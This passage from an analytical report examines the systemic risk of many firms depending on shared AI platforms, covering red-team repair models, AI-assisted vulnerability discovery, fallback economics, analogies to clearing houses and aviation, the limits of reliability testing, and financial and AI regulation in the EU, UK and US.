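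At the highest level, SL5, security and availability can conflict. SL5 puts security well ahead of availability, so engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. A platform could become much harder to steal from but take longer to recover from an outage. A hospital that depends on it might reasonably prefer SL4 and a faster repair.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

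Testing helps only if somebody repairs what it finds and the repair lasts. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) works out when these steps are enough. Suppose there are N possible attacks, each round of testing has at least a chance ε of finding each attack that still works, and every repair is permanent. The chance that any attack still works after t rounds is then at most N(1 − ε)^t. With 1,000 attacks and a 5% chance of finding each one per round, 199 rounds are enough for 95% confidence that none remains.

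ε is the chance of finding the attack that testers are least likely to find. If a company's own team would never think of a certain attack, ε is zero and more rounds by the same team won't help. This is a good argument for paying outsiders who work differently, even if they are no more skilled. But the guarantee fails if new attacks keep becoming possible, as they do when a developer gives a model longer inputs or more tools. Testers can then eventually find any particular attack, but at every moment some other attack still works. Further training can also undo an old repair.

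The same need for repair arises in the free software beneath AI services. One fix to a common library protects everyone who installs it, so each user can wait for somebody else to pay for it. Project Glasswing is an attempt to solve this problem. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that in April Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, to search their own code for flaws. Anthropic also used its models to scan important open-source projects. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd, 2026) describes how the company later merged Glasswing with another programme into three tiers of access.

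The models found flaws far faster than people could deal with them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the position on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models reported | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people outside Anthropic | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Disclosed to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
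| Marked as fixed | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which gives 0.6%. That is a harsh measure, because nobody had told the maintainers about most of the candidates. The fixes were 4% of the findings disclosed to them, which is still very low. VulnCheck had found only 15 new fixes between September and early November, but by the end of the month the total was 629, or 12% of disclosed findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The sudden rise suggests that the records had lagged behind the repairs.

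Maintainers, many of them volunteers, also have to read reports that they end up rejecting. VulnCheck says the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic had already acknowledged a shortage of people to check findings. Paying more people to confirm and fix flaws would probably do more good now than finding flaws faster.

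Delay in fixing flaws is also becoming more dangerous. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) cuts the time before Anthropic publicly discloses a serious flaw from 90 days to 30. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) explains that AI makes others more likely to find the same flaw. A shorter deadline puts pressure on maintainers, but if they can't meet it, attackers will learn of flaws that nobody has fixed.

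Removing code may be cheaper than repairing it. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) describes an effort to reduce the number of ways attackers can get into 25 open-source projects, and quotes the researcher Halvar Flake calling this "the one thing that reliably works". RAND makes the same approach the main theme of its Security Level 3 (SL3). If a gateway drops support for 50 models nobody uses, its operators no longer have to secure the code that connected to them.

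### A fallback that works

Users can also pay to protect themselves against outages. A service that is available 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. At $2,000 an hour, that downtime costs a firm $88,000 a year. Suppose a second supplier costs $30,000 a year to keep ready, and an untested switch to it works half the time. The backup then saves an average of $44,000 a year, a net gain of $14,000. If regular tests cost another $15,000 a year and raise the success rate to 90%, the saving rises to about $79,000 and the net gain to $34,000. In this example, the tests return more per dollar than the second supplier does without them.

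A useful way for a firm to test its fallback is to move real work to it for a day. The firm has to repeat the test when either supplier changes its model. If outages cost the firm little, keeping and testing a fallback may cost more than it saves, and waiting for service to return is the sensible plan. Faster repair can also make a fallback unnecessary, as in Chen and colleagues' repair-queue model.

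The best fallback depends on the task. A smaller model from the same provider is cheap and needs little adjustment, but it fails if the provider does. An open-weight model on the firm's own computers keeps working if a provider has an outage or withdraws its service, but it may be less capable and somebody has to maintain it. Manual work avoids AI failures but is the slowest option. A hospital might use a second model to draft letters and keep enough radiologists to read urgent scans without AI.

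Firms also need to ask who else has chosen the same fallback. If a provider with half the market fails and all its customers turn to a rival with a quarter, the rival has three times its usual traffic. A fallback that worked in every test could then fail because the tests didn't include the other customers' traffic. A customer can pay for reserved capacity, or decide in advance which work will stop.

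Each fallback also helps firms without one. If half the 100 firms can switch successfully, the cost of a shared failure falls by 65%, from 1,000 to 354, because fewer firms compete for the same help. A firm that considers only its own outages will therefore buy too little backup, just as the provider in the earlier example bought too little security. A shared platform must still be reliable, because fallbacks would also help users of separate platforms. If half the users had a fallback under either arrangement, the break-even failure rate would rise only from 0.34% to 0.39%.

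Silent errors won't trigger a fallback, so the firm also has to check a sample of answers against known results or a different model's answers, and decide beforehand how many errors would justify switching.

### Clearing houses and aircraft

Finance already has single points of failure that regulators encourage. A central clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade and completes it if either side goes bankrupt. This prevents one bankruptcy from spreading through the market, but the failure of the clearing house could be disastrous.

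International standards from 2012 therefore require each clearing house to be able to survive the default of its largest member in extreme but plausible conditions. The most complex or internationally important must be able to survive the default of their two largest members. All clearing houses must also aim to resume work within two hours of a disruption. Members post collateral against their own trades and pay into a common fund for losses that the collateral doesn't cover. In 2018 a single trader's default used up about two-thirds of the common fund at Nasdaq's Swedish clearing house, but the clearing house survived.

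The most useful part of the clearing house model for AI is how it covers losses. Members who create more risk pay more into a shared fund, and the clearing house usually uses some of its own capital before it uses the surviving members' money. An AI provider whose own money would be used first in a similar fund would have a stronger reason to prevent failures. But it would be hard to decide how large the fund should be. A clearing house can recalculate its exposure every day from its members' trades and market prices, whereas an AI provider often doesn't know what its customers use the model for.

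Aircraft depend on computers whose work pilots may be unable to take over during a flight. The Airbus A320 has two types of flight-control computer, from different manufacturers and with different processors and software. If all of them fail, pilots still have limited mechanical control. Regulators approve the design and later changes. Airlines accept the cost because they have no choice and because each design stays in service for decades.

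Aircraft certification has also failed. Regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX with software that relied on a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Regulators then grounded the whole fleet, in the United States for 20 months. Withdrawing a flawed design everywhere is a sound response when passengers can take another aircraft. Withdrawing an AI model that hospitals couldn't work without would be much harder, so the ability to switch a model off depends on the fallbacks its users keep.

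Aviation's method is also hard to apply to AI models. Engineers can check each change to an aircraft computer against a precise specification, but nobody can write down everything a general AI model should do, and developers replace their models every few months. The method is better suited to the software around a model. For example, a provider could use two separately built programs to control what an AI agent may do, and require both to approve any irreversible action.

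### What testing cannot prove

The hundred firms wanted a platform with less than a 0.34% chance of failing in any given year. To show this from experience with 95% confidence, they would need about 900 years of operation without a failure.

A shorter record without failures is weak evidence that a platform meets the target. A platform that meets it has a 97% chance of getting through ten years without failing, while one with a 2% chance of failing each year has an 82% chance. If a buyer initially thinks a platform is equally likely to be either kind, ten years without a failure should raise the buyer's confidence that it meets the target only from 50% to 54%.

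Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that if the only evidence about a system is that it has run for some time without failing, there is roughly an even chance that it will run for the same time again without failing. High confidence in a much longer period requires strong evidence of another kind, which they doubted was available for complex software. Butler and Finelli came to the same conclusion about the aviation standard of one failure in a billion hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets that standard would take about 340,000 years of testing, or 340 years with 1,000 computers running at once.

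Sharing a platform leaves less evidence about how often failures happen. If a hundred separate platforms each have a 2% chance of failing in a given year, about two will fail each year, and their average failure rate will become clear within a decade or two. A single shared platform adds only one year of experience per year, however many customers it has, and a major change to the platform makes the earlier years less relevant.

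Some faults are easier to test for because a provider can put millions of questions to a model in a day and measure its errors on them quite precisely. But this testing doesn't help with kinds of question it didn't include, attackers who look for inputs that make the model fail, or a fire at a data centre.

The size of a failure is much easier to check than its probability. A provider that claims a fault can reach only ten of its 100 customers can switch off one cell and count how many customers lose service. A customer can disconnect the platform for a day and see whether the fallback works. These tests take days, while measuring the probability of a rare failure can take centuries. The tests could still miss a fault that spreads unexpectedly.

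## What the law requires of shared providers

A regulator with the right powers could make a provider switch off part of its platform and count the customers affected. Whether any regulator has those powers depends on the provider's country and its customers' industry. The strictest rules are in finance, and lawmakers wrote them mainly with cloud computing services in mind.

### Europe's oversight of suppliers to finance

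The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Most of its duties fall on banks, insurers and other financial firms. But the EU's three financial supervisory authorities can designate a technology supplier as critical and oversee it directly. The authorities consider how much disruption the supplier's failure would cause, how important its customers are, whether those customers need it for essential work, and how easily it could be replaced.

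ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities started from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. For critical functions, firms must also list important subcontractors, so the registers could show that ten banks with ten different vendors all depend on one AI model, if the vendors disclose which model they use.

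In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. No specialist AI developer was on the list, and none had been added by early December 2026. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris expected AI developers to qualify in future but gave no timetable. Marc Andries, who directs the oversight, indicated that AI companies were interested in joining. DORA lets suppliers apply for designation themselves.

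The lead overseer, one of the three authorities, can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes. If a supplier withholds information or blocks an inspection, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion a year, that is about €2.7 million a day, or €500 million over six months. The overseer cannot fine a supplier for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can make financial firms stop using the supplier, but if the firms have no substitute, this would cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent.

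The overseers also have less power outside the EU. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control they have over cloud providers. A critical supplier must have a subsidiary in the EU, but the overseer can inspect premises elsewhere only if the supplier consents and the local authorities don't object. Most of what an inspector would want to see at an American AI developer is probably in the United States.

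### Critical third parties in Britain

In Britain the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, usually on the advice of the financial regulators. A supplier qualifies if its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties* describes a procedure that includes a three-month stage after the Treasury first writes to the company. The Treasury designates companies, not models, so it matters little if an AI developer replaces its leading model during that stage.

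The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that five more followed in November, all suppliers of financial data, software or payment services. None of the nine is a specialist AI developer, and the government expects the total to remain small.

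According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, oversight covers only the systemic services that a company provides to the financial sector. It might therefore cover a model that banks use through Google's cloud, if regulators consider that service systemic, but it does not cover a similar model that a bank buys directly from OpenAI.

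The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority enforce the rules jointly. They can give a provider directions, criticise it publicly, or restrict or ban its services to financial firms, but they can't fine it. A UK ban has the same weakness as an EU one.

### The AI Act's idea of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models whatever industry uses them, and it places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model may be in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must test them, including with deliberate attacks, and must also reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever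 is higher, and to restrict or withdraw a model.

These duties partly address the danger of many users failing together. The legal definition covers harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain", and the Commission can consider how many business users a model has when deciding which models to include. But the risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues conclude from this that a risk counts only if it is significantly greater in those models than in less advanced ones.

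Suppose 200 banks use a model that wrongly rejects the same borrowers. If older models make this mistake just as often, it isn't a systemic risk under the Act, however many people can't get a loan. The voluntary code that explains the duties focuses on four other dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must consider other risks too, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that discrimination or false information will get much attention in practice.

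Each developer also assesses only its own models. If three developers' models share a blind spot, nobody has to measure the overlap.

The Act also does not cover most outages. A disruption of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident only if it is both serious and irreversible, or if it causes another listed harm, such as a death. Airlines and email users recovered from the failures of 2024 and 2026, so similar failures of an AI model might not qualify.

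Hacker and colleagues propose defining systemic risk separately from deciding which developers have extra duties. Lawmakers could then recognise the danger of a widely used older model and still exempt small companies from paperwork. This would be a clear improvement, but assessing each model separately would still miss flaws that several models share.

### What American bank examiners can see

The Bank Service Company Act lets US regulators examine work that a supplier does for a bank as if the bank did it itself. This power applies once the supplier has a contract with the bank, so no one has to designate the supplier first, and an AI developer could be subject to it today. The law's list of covered services includes bookkeeping, accounting and "similar functions". A model that records transactions probably qualifies, but it is less clear whether one that writes code for the bank's website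 does. Regulators can also issue orders to suppliers.

The United States has no counterpart to the British and European designation regimes. In 2019 two members of Congress unsuccessfully asked regulators to designate the largest cloud providers as financial utilities. Federal law also has no counterpart to the AI Act's systemic-risk duties. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents, but not ordinary outages.

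The four regimes also differ in how much they require from suppliers and how much they leave to customers:

| | EU: DORA | UK: critical third parties | EU: AI Act | US: bank suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Financial firms test important systems every year | Provider tests its services against severe disruption | Developer tests the model for systemic risks | Examiners review the supplier's controls |
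| Incident reports | Firms report major incidents, usually within 24 hours | Provider tells regulators and affected firms | Developer reports serious harm | Supplier tells banks about disruption likely to last four hours |
| Recovery time | Each firm sets its own | Provider sets a limit for each service | None | None in the act |
| Exit plans | Firms need them for critical functions | Provider plans for an orderly end to the service | None | Left to banks |

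Only the British rules require the supplier itself to set a limit on disruption and plan for customers to leave. Under DORA, overseers check a critical supplier's arrangements, but the supplier's customers have most of the detailed duties.

### A model that stays online and gives wrong answers

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) divides the rules into two groups. The first, which includes the AI Act, covers whether a system is safe, fair and accurate. The second, which includes DORA, covers whether a service can continue when something fails. A bank can meet the first group's requirements with an excellent model and still be unable to work without it. Shelby says different departments usually handle the two groups and rarely share records, so a bank may check a model carefully for bias without considering what would replace it.

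Resilience rules also tend to measure failure by how long a service is down. If a lender receives 10,000 applications a day, a four-hour outage delays about 1,700 of them. A model that stays online but wrongly rejects 2% of applicants for 30 days denies loans to 6,000 people, yet the lender records no downtime. Anthropic's first bug of August 2025 lasted about 30 days.

Regulators could try to interpret the existing rules broadly. DORA's definition of an incident includes harm to the integrity of data, which might cover some wrong answers. But the incident must also compromise a system's security, and a routine update that makes a model worse may not do that. The AI Act requires accuracy in high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but Shelby notes that a deal reached in May 2026 postponed those rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

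The rules similarly fail to cover some unannounced model changes. Under DORA, a contract for a critical function must oblige the supplier to warn its customer of anything that might stop it from meeting the agreed service levels. If those levels cover only speed and availability, the supplier can replace the model without notice as long as it still meets them. The British rules are better because they require designated providers to manage changes carefully, but no AI developer has been designated yet.

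Shelby proposes that firms set a limit on wrong answers as well as on downtime, and switch to a fallback when the model exceeds it. This needn't be expensive. Suppose a model normally gets 2% of cases wrong, and a bank sends it 1,000 fresh cases with known answers each day. The bank should see about 20 errors a day, or about 40 if the error rate doubles. An alarm set at 32 errors would catch the doubling on about nine days in ten and give a false alarm on fewer than one day in a hundred.

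Shelby concedes that monitoring is much harder when the supplier runs the model and can change it without notice. A bank can still send test cases to such a model, but it can't find out why the answers changed. For loans, the bank may also need years to learn which answers were right.

The paper also sorts AI systems by what would happen if they disappeared. A firm can replace some with another model and revert to slower methods for others, but a third group has no fallback. If a bank deletes its old fraud rules after replacing them with a model, its fraud checks join the third group. Shelby adds that a system also belongs there if its fallback is written down but no staff are trained to use it. If supervisors collected these classifications and tested a sample, they would have a count of working backups, which their surveys don't provide.

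### Whether to designate AI developers

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the government to designate the AI and cloud providers that are critical to finance. The best reason to include AI developers is that no single customer can find out how many others depend on the same model, or make the developer reveal which clouds it uses. A provider that bears little of its customers' losses will also tend to spend too little on reliability.

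Outside suppliers are already a large source of technology failures, though not the largest. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) describes the first annual report under DORA. If suppliers cause about a third of failures, even perfect oversight of them would not prevent the other two-thirds.

One objection to designation is that it could entrench the largest firms, even though they bear its direct costs, which by itself should help their smaller rivals. A cautious bank might prefer a supplier that regulators already watch, and a company that has just grown large enough to be designated could find the costs heavy. A flat fee of £2 million would be 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns £10 billion and 2% for one that earns £100 million. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that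 British regulators are consulting on the design of the fee until 19 January 2027.

Designation might also look like a promise that the government would rescue the company. Customers would then worry less about backups, and investors would lend to the company at lower rates than to its rivals. The British government has tried to prevent this. A minister's letter, summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026), says designation "does not imply any judgement on the quality, security or reliability" of a service. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) adds that designation isn't the same as authorisation, and that financial firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

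Those disclaimers may not convince anyone. But if a developer's collapse would stop banks from working, people will expect a rescue whether or not the developer is on a list. That expectation comes mainly from the banks' dependence on the developer, so tested fallbacks would reduce it more than leaving the developer unsupervised would.

Rules can also delay access to new models. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith criticises an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that could make a developer a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre uses its model. The delays happened under other rules, so they don't show what this amendment would do. The bill would extend oversight well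 beyond finance, but it was still before Parliament in late November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

On balance, the case for designation is good if the duties stay narrow. Financial supervisors know how to check recovery plans, dependence on cloud providers and whether customers are notified of changes. They are much less equipped to judge whether a general-purpose model gives correct answers, and trying to do so would probably delay releases and look like official approval of the model.

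### Portability and limits on concentration

The law can also make it easier to leave a supplier. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud and similar services a right to switch. A supplier can require at most two months' notice, and must normally complete the move within another 30 days. From 12 January 2027 it can't charge for switching.

This helps less with AI models than with storage. A bank can take its data and prompts to a new supplier, but the new model will respond to the same prompts differently, so the bank has to repeat its tests. If it paid to adapt a closed model, it probably can't take the adapted weights with it. Shelby recommends putting a layer of software between applications and models to make switching easier, but this brings back the risk of a shared gateway.

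None of these regimes limits how much of a market one supplier may serve. DORA requires a financial firm to consider, before it signs a contract for a critical function, whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already relies on it heavily. But this assessment won't show that every competitor has chosen the same supplier. Supervisors can also press firms to diversify, and *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (Alexander, 2026) describes one such case.

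A cap of 50%, as Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems, would address that directly. Suppose 100 firms use one platform, and a failure that hits k firms causes a loss of k^1.5. Splitting the firms evenly between two platforms that fail independently, each as often as the original, would cut the average loss by about 29%. But if the second platform failed more than about 1.8 times as often as the first, the split would increase the average loss. A cap could therefore do harm when one supplier is much more reliable than the rest.

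A cap on brands would count two developers as separate even if they rented the same data centre. To be useful, the cap would have to apply to each failure domain (a set of services that a single fault can take down together), including the clouds and gateways the models depend on. Regulators would need to map those dependencies before they could set or enforce the cap.
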